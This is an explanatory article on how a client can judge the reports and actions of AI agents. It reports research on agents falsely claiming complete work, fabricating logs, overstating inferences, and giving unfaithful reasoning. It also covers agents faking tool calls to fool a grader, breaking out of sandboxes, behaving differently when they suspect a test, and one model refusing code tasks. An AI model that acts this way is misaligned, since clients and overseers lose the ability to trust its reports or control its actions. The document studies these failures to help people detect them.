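# Relying on AI agents: how to judge the evidence and actions a software agent reports to its client

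## What a client relies on when a software agent reports back

A software agent is a program that acts on behalf of a person or another program. The term is decades old, and for most of that time it referred to simple programs such as shopping bots and email sorters. Today it usually means an AI model that works on a task over many steps, choosing the steps itself and using other software. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them "with a degree of autonomy", using tools when a goal requires them.

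An agent's client is the person or organisation it acts for, which lawyers and economists call the "principal". Clients give agents work that would otherwise go to an employee or a contractor, such as repairing a program, booking a trip or looking into a business partner. They rarely watch the agent work. They write an instruction, do something else, and come back to a message about what the agent did and found.

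Suppose a company suspects its purchasing manager of a hidden interest in one of its suppliers and asks an agent to investigate. The agent reports five things. According to the public company register, the manager and the supplier's director share a registered address. Both have online accounts under the same username. A photograph shows them together. The agent found no other links between them. It has also requested a filing from the company registry, the office that keeps the register. The company has not seen the pages the agent used, and nobody there watched it send the request.

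### From the instruction to the final report

An AI model on its own only produces text. To look up the supplier's director, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names an outside program (a web search, a mailbox, the registry's search form) and gives the input for it. In the arrangement that Basu (2026) describes in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, the software around the model, called the runtime, runs that program and passes the output back. The model reads the output and writes its next request, and this loop may repeat dozens of times. The model can also hand part of the work, such as searching social media, to a subagent, a second agent that makes its own tool calls and returns its findings to the first. When the model treats the task as finished, it stops making calls and writes the final report.

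Besides the report, a commission leaves a transcript, the step-by-step record of the agent's messages, tool calls and their results. It may also change something in the outside world. The end state is the state of the outside world after the agent has finished. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains the difference on its engineering blog with a flight-booking agent. The agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the supplier case, the end state that matters is whether the registry has a request for the filing.

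The runtime logs tool calls as they happen. The model doesn't write that log, but it does write the final report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that this is unusual. Research on trust in automation developed around instruments and displays specified by a designer, whereas an agent's account of its work comes from the same process as the work.

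### What the client does not see

A final report is too short to mention most of an agent's work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much goes unmentioned in 5,851 real sessions between software developers and coding agents. On average, a session held about 61 tool calls and a final message just under four claims. When they matched claims to actions, they found that the reports referred to about one action in eleven. They also gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the kinds of action in the log; it recovered roughly a fifth. A summary can reasonably leave out forty file searches, and these figures do not show that anything important went missing. But neither figure depended on whether the session later needed human correction, so a client can infer little about whether the work needs correcting from how much of it the report mentions.

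In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents' reports convey about the state of the work. They extracted facts such as failed attempts and remaining risks from the full records of 37 coding tasks and turned them into 4,799 questions. An AI model scored 92.7% when it answered from the full record and 52.0% when it answered from the agent's reports alone. The gap was still 36 points on a sample of questions that two other models both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions. In one task, the agent had noticed that, with certain customised user accounts, changing a password and then opening the site on another device could produce a server error instead of an ordinary logout, but its reports did not convey this.

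Two human annotators attributed most of the gap (55% and 59%) to matters that the report mentioned in too little detail to answer a question about them, rather than to matters it left out. An example of such a sentence is "A photograph shows them together", with no date, place or origin. It is uncertain how far these figures apply to an investigation, because the readers were AI models and the tasks were all programming. A coding agent also delivers a program that the client can inspect, while an investigating agent may deliver only a report.

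Some clients can open the transcript, and a company that has received an accusation should want to. The transcript shows which pages the agent opened and what was on them, but not how the model got from those pages to its conclusions.

Part of the explanation is that providers withhold the "reasoning", the working notes that recent models write before they answer. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, users see only a summary of these notes, and a setting can omit even that. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Reasoning models*, describes the reasoning as not visible at all through the interface that outside programs use. An agent's own record is also incomplete when it delegates work, because subagents keep separate records. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had to gather those records separately before they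 could tell which files an agent and its subagents had read. They also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

Complete reasoning text would not settle the matter either, because it can misstate what drove the answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) test a model's explanations by changing one feature of the input, running the model many times, and checking whether its behaviour changes. In one case, a small model, Qwen3-8B, had to pick two shows from a list of fourteen and write a story about them. In its reasoning, the model attributed its choice of *Phineas and Ferb* to the show's fame, but it picked the show in all 30 runs when it was at the top of the list and in only 4 of 30 when it was at the bottom. This single example from a small model doesn't show how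 often reasoning text misstates the cause of an answer. Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none of them helped another model predict the results of such experiments better than the transcript alone did.

An agent might say it gave weight to the shared address because registers are reliable, when it really did so because the register came up first in its search. The company should treat the agent's stated reasons as further claims that may be wrong.

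### Five kinds of claim

What would make a sentence in the report false depends on what kind of claim it is. Basu sorts agents' claims by where the knowledge is supposed to come from, with categories borrowed from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy. A claim may rest on direct perception (for an agent, a tool's output), on inference, on the testimony of an outside source, or on absence, and he adds classes for comparisons and for claims with no evidence at all. The scheme has no class for things the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sort claims into actions, non-actions and outcomes, which covers deeds but not sources. An agent that both investigates and acts needs a list drawn from the two:

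| Kind of claim | In the supplier report | False if |
|---|---|---|
| Action done | The agent has requested a filing | No such request reached the registry |
| Thing observed | One username appears on two accounts | The account pages show different usernames |
| Source cited | The register lists one address for both people | The register lists different addresses |
| Inference drawn | The photograph shows the manager and the director | Either person in it is someone else |
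| Absence | The agent found no other links | Its results contained one, or it never searched |

An agent can really perform an action but do it to the wrong object, and a quick look does not catch this. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that combined two versions of a program, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the result somewhere other than where the user was waiting for the change. The filing could fail in a similar way. If the registry rejected the request because the fee was not paid, the transcript would still contain a genuine tool call, but the registry would have no filing.

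An observation is correct if the tool's output contains what the agent says it does. Yang and colleagues found an agent that had created four new task files and reported that the number of pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14, when the directory held ten. Only part of the username finding is an observation. The agent saw the same string of characters on two accounts, but it inferred that one account belongs to the manager and the other to the director. The company could confirm the string and still have the wrong people.

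An agent can cite a source correctly and still misinform the company. The register may indeed list the shared address, for example, even though the manager moved out years ago. Information can also be true when the citation for it is false. One of the faults Basu planted in his test cases is a reference to a web page that the agent never fetched, and the information attached to such a reference could still be true by luck.

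Inferences can fail even when every premise holds. Two people in a picture may resemble the manager and the director but be strangers. Inferences also tend to be stated with more certainty by the time they reach the client. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent looked for the cause of missing sound in a program. A delegated assessment suggested that one component *might* not be receiving audio. The final report asserted that the component's output carried no audio data, though the observations never isolated that component as the cause. In the same way, a subagent's "possibly the director" could reach the client as "shows them together."

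"Found no other links" is the hardest of the five to interpret. It is true if the agent searched and found nothing, however short the search, but a client will tend to take it to mean that no other links exist. Basu's software checks whether the tool returned an empty result, so a claim based on a search for a misspelt name would pass. Some claims of absence are plainly false, though. In the experiments of *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents worked in folders containing a file that could load in place of a genuine program component of the same name. One agent claimed that the file had never run, but the audit log showed 19 executions.

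### False, unsupported or deceptive

Yang and colleagues separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that go beyond it. They count both as unfaithful, but a claim with too little support may still be true. The statement about the silent audio component is one such claim. The photograph finding is another if the agent had only a resemblance as evidence and the two people really are the manager and the director.

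Neither fault amounts to deception, which is usually understood to require a speaker who believes the statement is false and makes it so that the hearer will believe it. In the filing example, the registry's website might have saved a draft and displayed a page that looked like a confirmation, which the agent misread. That would be an honest error. Or the connection might have dropped as the agent submitted the form, and the agent reported success without checking. Its statement would then have no support, whether or not the request arrived. Or the agent might have detected that no request went out and reported success anyway, so that the job would look finished. If the registry has no request on file, the statement is false in all three cases, and the company can find that out by asking the registry.

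Telling the three apart is much harder because it requires knowing what the model took to be true when it wrote the sentence. The best evidence is the model's reasoning text, but the provider may summarise or withhold it, and even the full text may misdescribe the cause of the sentence. Philosophers also disagree about whether language models have the kind of beliefs and intentions that deception requires.

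Researchers who count false reports leave intent out. Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim as a final response that reports work the agent's own transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. This criterion "requires no inference about intent", and it does not depend on whether the delivered work is good. A related error, false success, is a claim that a task is complete when the end state shows that it is not. A client can also apply both tests without judging intent, and has good reason to, because Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the coding reports they sampled. Intent still matters for what the client does next. If the agent misread a confirmation page, the client needs to give it a better tool, but an agent that writes whatever makes a job look finished will probably do so again on the next hard job.

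Both tests need a record that bears on the claim, and sometimes there is none. Yang and colleagues began with 395 claims for which the agent had admitted or corrected an error after a user challenged it. They still could not classify 56 of them, because the records did not establish what was true at the time.

Philosophers make a related distinction between relying on something and trusting someone. Annette Baier, in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), argued that trust is reliance on another's good will, and that people can be betrayed when they trust but only disappointed when they merely rely. In her example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and he would have disappointed them, but not betrayed them, if he had slept in one day. Katherine Hawley, in "Trust, Distrust and Commitment" (2014), replaced good will with commitment. On her account, trusting a person to do something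 means believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet it. On either account, the company can rely on its agent without trusting it, much as it relies on its accounting software, and need not decide whether a model is capable of good will or commitment. It may well trust the firm that supplies the agent, which has made promises and can break them. To rely on the finding about the shared address, the company needs reason to think the finding is true, which has to come from the record of how such agents perform and from the register itself.

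## How often agents give a false account of their own work

Most of the evidence on false reports comes from programming, because a coding agent's tool calls leave a record that researchers can compare with what it told the user. In OverclaimBench, the most direct test, Smyth and colleagues found that the agent's report was misleading about how much it had read in 55% of runs. They had designed the tasks to bring out this behaviour, so the rate is probably lower in an average job. Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37% of reports from ordinary coding work. Neither figure is an error rate for an investigation like the supplier case, but both are high enough that the company shouldn't accept a serious finding based on the report alone.

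### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to do five reviewing jobs, 20 times each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. The two text jobs were vetting 240 mathematical proofs and turning a software team's 519 planning documents into a brief on what to do next. The three code jobs were a security audit of a billing service, a review of a computing infrastructure's settings, and a decision on whether a payments program was ready for release.

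Every job in this test was feasible, whereas some other tests use impossible tasks. The tools worked, and the files for each job fitted into the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) of all eight proprietary models. The instructions put no pressure on the agents to look successful, and included a request for each agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

The researchers used the transcripts to check which files each agent had read. For each file, they listed the lines that occur in no other file, and they counted the file as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of a tool call by the agent or a subagent. This standard is generous, since one line out of several hundred is enough, so an agent could not be marked down for merely skimming a file. An AI judge (a language model that assesses another model's work, here Claude Opus 4.8) then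 compared the delivered report with the list of untouched files. It sorted the incomplete reviews into those that admitted the gap, those that did not disclose it and those that claimed to have covered everything.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). They admitted the gap in 152 of those runs, did not disclose it in 213 (27.5%) and claimed a complete review in 409 (52.8%). The last two groups, which Smyth and colleagues call "misleading", make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. Each model in the table had 100 runs, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 40.

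| Model | Incomplete reviews | Gap admitted | Gap not disclosed | Complete review claimed | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
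| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

The ranking depends on whether a client cares more about false claims of completeness or undisclosed gaps. Grok-4.6 rarely claimed falsely that a review was complete, and it did best on that measure by a wide margin. But it did not disclose the gap in 54 of its 82 incomplete reviews, so a client who wanted to hear about gaps would have been better off with Claude Opus 5.

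A client usually has only the agent's claim as evidence that a review was complete. The counts allow a rough estimate of how often that claim is false. If all 366 complete reviews came with a claim of completeness, then 409 of 775 such claims, or 53%, were false. If some of those reviews came without one, the false share was higher.

Agents claimed a complete review about as often in runs where they had covered less than a tenth of the material as in runs where they had covered nearly all of it. They read every measurable line in only 19.3% of all runs. Even among the runs where they touched every file, they read less than half of the lines in 17.8%.

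### What the agents missed

Before the runs, the researchers planted between one and four serious defects in each set of files. The defects included a fraud alarm that triggered no response and a backup job that reported success while failing. The researchers also recorded every line an agent would need to see to find each defect.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects (720 of 1,237 checks, where a check is one defect in one run). Agents that left a gap undisclosed missed 42.0%, and agents that touched every file missed 32.4%. Whether the agent had read the evidence explains most of this. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had appeared in their tool results, but only 1.8% of the time when any were missing.

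Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, at 76.8%. An agent can report honestly on poor work, but the client then at least knows that more remains to be done.

Smyth and colleagues summarise the comparison as a factor of 1.8. In one place they describe this as the relative chance that a run misses at least one defect, but it is based on counts of individual defects. They also pool tasks of very different difficulty, so the factor does not isolate the effect of a false claim.

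In the supplier case, a false claim about how many filings the agent checked would most weaken the finding of no other links. If the agent said it had gone through all of the supplier's filings but had opened only a third of them, the rest could contain a second shared address.

Some agents read the evidence and still missed the defect. In a side experiment, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model approved the proof after restating its faulty step in the correct form, as though the file had contained that version. In the same reports, it said that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification, although one step, the faulty one, had none. The researchers suspect that the model recognised a familiar argument and rebuilt it from memory, but they have not established this. A list of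 opened files would not reveal the error, because the agent had opened the right file.

### Work handed to subagents

Delegation might help with long reviews, since several agents can divide the files among them. Smyth and colleagues tested this by running six of the models through the five jobs again. They instructed the agent to give substantial parts of the review to subagents in 600 runs, and not to do so in another 600.

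Delegation raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. It also reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, so the share of misleading reports across all 600 runs in each condition fell from 46.0% to 30.5%. Among the reviews that remained incomplete, however, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents do not make reports more honest. A client who requires delegation can expect fewer misleading reports overall, but when a gap does remain, the agent is less likely to mention it.

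A main agent that delegates relies on its subagents' summaries much as the client relies on the final report. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims without verifying them, which is one way an error can reach the client. OverclaimBench does not measure how often this happens, because it counts the reading of the main agent and its subagents together and judges only the delivered report. If files went unread, it cannot distinguish a subagent that skipped them and called its share done from a main agent that never assigned them. Yang and colleagues leave the question for future research and point out that no human reads the summaries subagents send to the main agent. If a subagent in the supplier case searched one social network and returned "nothing relevant", the main agent could report "no other links" without seeing any of the search results.

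### How far the test applies

Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to all work by agents. They chose large collections, nested folders and defects whose evidence was spread over several files, partly because real projects look like that and partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker, though Claude Opus 5 still had the lowest misleading share. The twenty repetitions show how much a model's behaviour varies within a task, but they don't make the five tasks more representative.

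The test has little in common with a job such as looking up one address in a company register. It is much closer to searching several hundred filings and messages for any trace of a hidden interest, which is also long and tedious, and where the evidence may be in any of the files.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. If agents overclaim more when they believe nobody is watching, the rates in OverclaimBench are too low. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

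### Evidence from ordinary use

Logs of everyday work avoid both problems, since nobody designed the tasks and there was no test for the agents to suspect. But a false report often becomes visible only when a user notices it.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents from public projects. They used a language model to find places where a developer objected to something the agent did, then ran a second pass to remove cases that the conversation did not support, which left 16,118 episodes. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported the state of its own work, usually by saying something was finished or working when it was not. In over a quarter of these false reports, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a condition set by the developer when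 it had not.

The 22.58% is a share of objections, not of sessions, and a single session can contain several objections or none. It amounts to roughly 3,640 episodes, or about 18 per hundred sessions. The true number of false reports must be higher, because the logs don't record those that developers missed or fixed without comment.

Tang and colleagues also found that false reports made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The total number of episodes per user message fell over the same period, so agents did not necessarily make more false reports. Some of the growth may come from a change in the tools people used. False reports make up 26.66% of episodes with agents that developers run from a command line and 20.36% with agents inside a code editor, and the command-line sessions cluster in the later months. The rise is not statistically significant within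 either group.

Yang and colleagues drew a random sample of sessions, whether or not anyone had complained, and compared one report from each with the records of the work. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained a false or unsupported claim. Of those 162, 62 had one such claim and 57 had three or more. Because the 37% is a share of reports, it is closer to what a client wants to know. But it includes reports whose only fault is a wrong number, and the developers in the sample had all chosen to publish their logs. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their sample and do not extend it to all coding agents.

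In 69.3% of the 339 admitted errors that could be classified, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Only 13 claims (3.8%) were wrong about whether or when an action had taken place, or about what it had changed. In one typical case, a user wanted to see all the serious findings of a security scan. The agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page. The default did change, but the page had its own setting and still requested 100.

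An investigating agent could make the same kind of mistake by searching the register under one spelling of the director's name and reporting that it had checked all his companies. The main harm to users from such errors was lost time. Sorting out a disputed claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent activity, though a tenth of cases took more than half an hour.

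The worst cases tend to end up in public complaints. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) examined 16,586 problem reports that users of AI coding tools had filed on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. They confirmed 547 safety failures. In 86 of these, the agent claimed without support to have done or investigated something, which they label "deception". In 53 it produced forged evidence such as a fake log ("fabrication"), and in 50 it presented a flawed or unchecked solution very confidently ("false assurance"). The labels describe the output and don't imply intent. One failure can carry several labels, so the three counts should not be added together. They also can't show how often agents do these things, because users don't file problem reports about sessions that went well.

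In one of these cases, a developer had told the agent to add new code without modifying existing code. The agent changed a settings file anyway. When the developer objected, the agent claimed that it had undone the change and that a comparison of the two versions showed no differences, but the change was still there. The fabrications are the most worrying group for a client, because people tend to accept a log or confirmation pasted into a report as proof.

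An anecdote suggests that the pattern in OverclaimBench also occurs outside the laboratory. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, relays a case from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A user gave Anthropic's coding agent 80 files to review one by one, and it returned a full report on all 80 after opening 11. The story is second-hand and does not show how often this happens, but the task was ordinary.

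### What developers measure themselves

AI companies publish a safety report called a system card when they release a model, and some now test for false reports by the model. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. A client comparing such figures needs to check what each one is a percentage of, because a rate over real traffic includes many easy requests, while a rate from a test depends on how hard the company made the test.

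The headline verdict of a system card usually concerns something other than how often the model misreports its own work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, describes the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. A model could pose little risk of that kind and still regularly overstate how many files it had read.

### Why agents misreport their work

An agent that falsely claims to have finished a task has left work undone and then hidden it. Cost may explain the undone work. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon whom Nolan interviewed, says that the people who grade answers during training favour long ones. Long answers are expensive to produce, so developers also train models to be concise, and if they push too hard, the models do less than the user asked. After a director at the chip company AMD audited nearly 7,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding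 agent and called it "lazy", Anthropic gave several technical causes in 2026, including an attempt to make the model more concise. Neither explanation covers the false report, such as an agent claiming to have opened 80 files when it opened 11.

Smyth and colleagues look for the cause of the false claim in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. They discuss three ways this could go wrong.

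The grader may reward an agent for appearing to finish its task. If the grader sees only the final report, a false claim to have read everything scores as well as a true one, and an honest admission of a gap may score worse than either. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3. Smyth and colleagues cite the investigation as evidence that models claim actions they never took. OpenAI later attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

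This is the best evidence for any of the three explanations, because OpenAI knows how it trained the model, but it concerns one model from 2025. Yang and colleagues mention a more recent parallel. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return, learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. But Yang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an AI judge preferred persuasive answers with no information about the task in less than 1% of comparisons.

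A second possibility is that the grader sees everything but gives one score for the whole run. An agent might do nine-tenths of a review well, find the important defects and then falsely write that it read every file. If the run scores well overall, training reinforces the false sentence along with the good work. Smyth and colleagues say that a single score does not inherently favour overclaiming. It can let a false sentence through, but something else has to make that sentence raise the score. They offer no experiment that separates the effect of a single score from the effect of what the grader can see.

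The remaining explanation, goal misgeneralisation, could be true even if the grader never rewarded a false report. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did the work it reported, then the goals "finish the work" and "say that the work is finished" earned the same rewards. The model could have learned either goal, and the difference would appear only later, on a job that is much harder to finish than to report as finished. Simpler file collections did not reliably produce overclaiming, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found the most cheating on its hardest tasks. Both observations fit this explanation, but they fit equally well with the explanation that the grader was easily fooled, since a model also gains more from fooling a grader when the work is hard.

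To tell the explanations apart, someone would have to know whether false reports earned rewards during training, or train similar models with different graders and compare them. Smyth and colleagues did neither and say that testing the cause was beyond the scope of their work. Tang and colleagues also suggest that rewards might lead to false reports by favouring completion over honest reporting, but they could not determine a cause for 48% of the false reports in their logs.

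One incident suggests that some agents adapt their behaviour to a grader they expect. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Smyth and colleagues' summary of METR's investigation, agents that expected the test's scorer to read their transcripts tried ways of tampering with them, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. A hacking test is an extreme setting, but the incident shows that a transcript is sound evidence only if the agent could not have altered it.

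Rewards may not explain every false report. An agent might lose track of which files it has opened, or rely on a subagent's careless summary. The counts in OverclaimBench include an unknown number of such mistakes.

### What might lower the rate

To reduce false reports, OpenAI says it trained models on tasks that could not be done and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after this change, but in OverclaimBench they still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, with an explicit claim of completeness in 48.4%. The training may still have had some effect, since the earlier o3 model was never tested and may have done even worse. It may also have worked on impossible tasks without carrying over to tedious ones.

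*Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, an online commentary on Anthropic's own test results, reports that honesty improved greatly in that model, especially when it works as an agent, but that the model also became somewhat easier to manipulate. It gives as the likely reason that Anthropic removed some training against manipulation to avoid dishonesty. The newer Claude Opus 5 admitted its gaps more often than any other model in OverclaimBench, in 25 of 61 incomplete reviews. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model of the same generation, did so in only 13 of 75. Within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models were more honest about incomplete reviews, so a client can't fix the problem just by paying for the strongest model.

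Rates of a related kind of misconduct have fallen quickly. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and gave them tasks, most of which they could solve only by breaking out. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Developers can evidently change this behaviour a great deal between versions. But the figures measure rule-breaking rather than false reporting, and Mythos 5.2 is one of the models that most often suspected a test.

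Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction will be enough. They cite research in which models that had learned to cheat their graders in coding tasks went on to misbehave more widely. Standard safety training removed the wider misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but not when the models worked as agents. Smyth and colleagues recommend comparing each final report with evidence from the full transcript, and Yang and colleagues propose that graders score the report separately from the work.

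That approach has two risks. A model may learn to write false claims that the detection tool misses. And if graders penalise only falsehoods, the safest report is one that says almost nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing graders on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. All three should get the same mark for the work, and the accurate one should get the best mark for reporting.

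## Choosing a software agent, a human investigator or both

Instead of an agent, the company could use a person, such as a private investigator or someone in its own legal department. People also skip files, overstate what they did and accuse the wrong person, so the error rates of software are of little use in choosing until the company compares them with those of people. The company can also divide the job between the two, because an investigation consists of separate tasks, and some suit software far better than others.

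### What a person can find out and answer for

How much the shared address proves depends on the building. If it is a small house, two people registered there almost certainly know each other, but if it is an office that forwards mail for several hundred companies, they may never have met. An investigator can go there, read the names at the door and talk to the receptionist. An agent can look for photographs of the street, which may be years old.

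Human investigators also have an advantage in interviews, because they can persuade a reluctant former bookkeeper to talk and follow an unexpected answer with an unplanned question. They should not be relied on to spot liars, though. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled many experiments and found that people told lies from truths correctly 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

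An investigator can also say how she knows something. She might report that she stood in the lobby on Tuesday and that the receptionist told her both men collect their post there, and the company can check each part of that. People's accounts of their own reasoning deserve less confidence. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked, virtually all of them denied that position had mattered. The model that chose a show by its place in a list, and then gave the show's fame as its reason, made much the same mistake. The company should therefore rely more on where the investigator went and whom she spoke to than on her reasons for believing the receptionist.

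If the dispute reaches a court, a lawyer can question the investigator under oath, whereas separate rules cover a program's output. An investigator who invents an interview also risks a lawsuit, her reputation and, in most American states, her licence. No such penalty applies to a model that makes a false report, although its provider may lose customers. These penalties deter only errors that someone is likely to discover, and an investigator who charges by the hour can earn more by reporting work she didn't do.

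### Which duties disappear when the agent is software

American law imposes duties on anyone who acts as another person's agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow, gives the usual definition. Agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. An investigator who takes instructions from the company would often fit this definition, depending on the facts.

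Such an agent must act loyally for the client, stay within her authority and follow lawful instructions. She may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with her work, or use the client's confidential information for her own purposes. According to Saylor Academy's law textbook, she may not use that information even after she stops working for the client. The purchasing manager is also the company's agent, and a secret interest in a supplier would ordinarily breach his duties. He would have a defence if the company had consented after he disclosed all the material facts.

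The duty to inform matters most to a client who sees only a final report. Section 8.11 of the Restatement requires an agent to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that she knows, or should know, the client would want, unless doing so would breach a superior duty to someone else. vLex's *Chapter 3-13 Agency Actions*, a guide for litigators, also lists full disclosure of material information among an agent's duties, and adds that a client can seek many different remedies for a breach. An investigator who had opened only a third of the supplier's filings would have to say so if she knew the company was relying on a complete search.

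Section 8.12 requires an agent to keep and render accounts of the money and property she handles for the client. It doesn't mention interview notes or a list of searches, so a client who wants those should require them in the contract.

None of this binds a software agent, because the legal definition of agency requires two persons, and the second must be able to consent. The official commentary on the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Calling the program an "agent" doesn't change this, because popular or industry usage does not control whether an agency exists in law, a rule the Colorado Judicial Branch cites in notes on its jury instructions. Kleinberger (2011) explains in a textbook that people argue about these legal labels because the duties depend on them.

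A person may still owe the company these duties, depending on how it obtained the software. If an employee runs the agent, she must report what she knows about its work, including that half the searches failed. If the company hires an investigation firm that uses an agent, the firm owes its duties for the whole job. The Restatement makes a human agent responsible for the subagents she appoints, and although a program is not legally a subagent, it would be odd if the firm owed less for work it gave to software. But if a director types the instruction into a service bought from an AI provider, probably nobody owes the company an agent's duty to inform it. The provider's obligations then come mainly from its contract and general law, and the contract may not promise a truthful final report.

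### Speed, breadth and cheap repetition

The first reason to use a software agent is the amount of material to search. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies of AI in investigations that use publicly available information. It describes relevant traces as scattered over millions of web pages, social networks and messaging channels, in many languages and constantly changing. An agent can search several of these sources in one run and operate specialised tools that would each have required a trained analyst. In the supplier case, it could search for every spelling of the director's name in the registers of twenty countries before a human investigator had finished searching the first register.

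An agent also leaves a fuller record than most people do, because its runtime can log every tool call and result, while few investigators write down every page they open. A second person can then go through the same pages in the same order. Both the agent's transcript and an investigator's notebook omit much of the reasoning behind the work.

A software agent's largest advantage may be that it can repeat a search cheaply. Suppose one search misses a second shared address 40% of the time. If three runs are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. In practice the runs aren't independent, because the same model tends to make the same mistakes. If it misses the address because the register uses a former name that the model never tries, a tenth run will miss it too. Repetition also produces more false alarms. If each run has a 5% chance of reporting a false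 link, the chance of at least one in three independent runs is about 14%. The company can use extra runs to find leads, but it shouldn't treat three reports of the same link as three independent pieces of evidence.

Confidentiality may be a reason not to use a software agent. With a commercial AI service, every query passes through the provider's computers, and the queries here would name an employee whom the company has not yet accused of anything. Palmieri and colleagues note that researchers in several of the studies consider this unacceptable for sensitive work. One of the studies shows that an investigator can run an adequate model on local machines instead.

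### Human investigators make mistakes too

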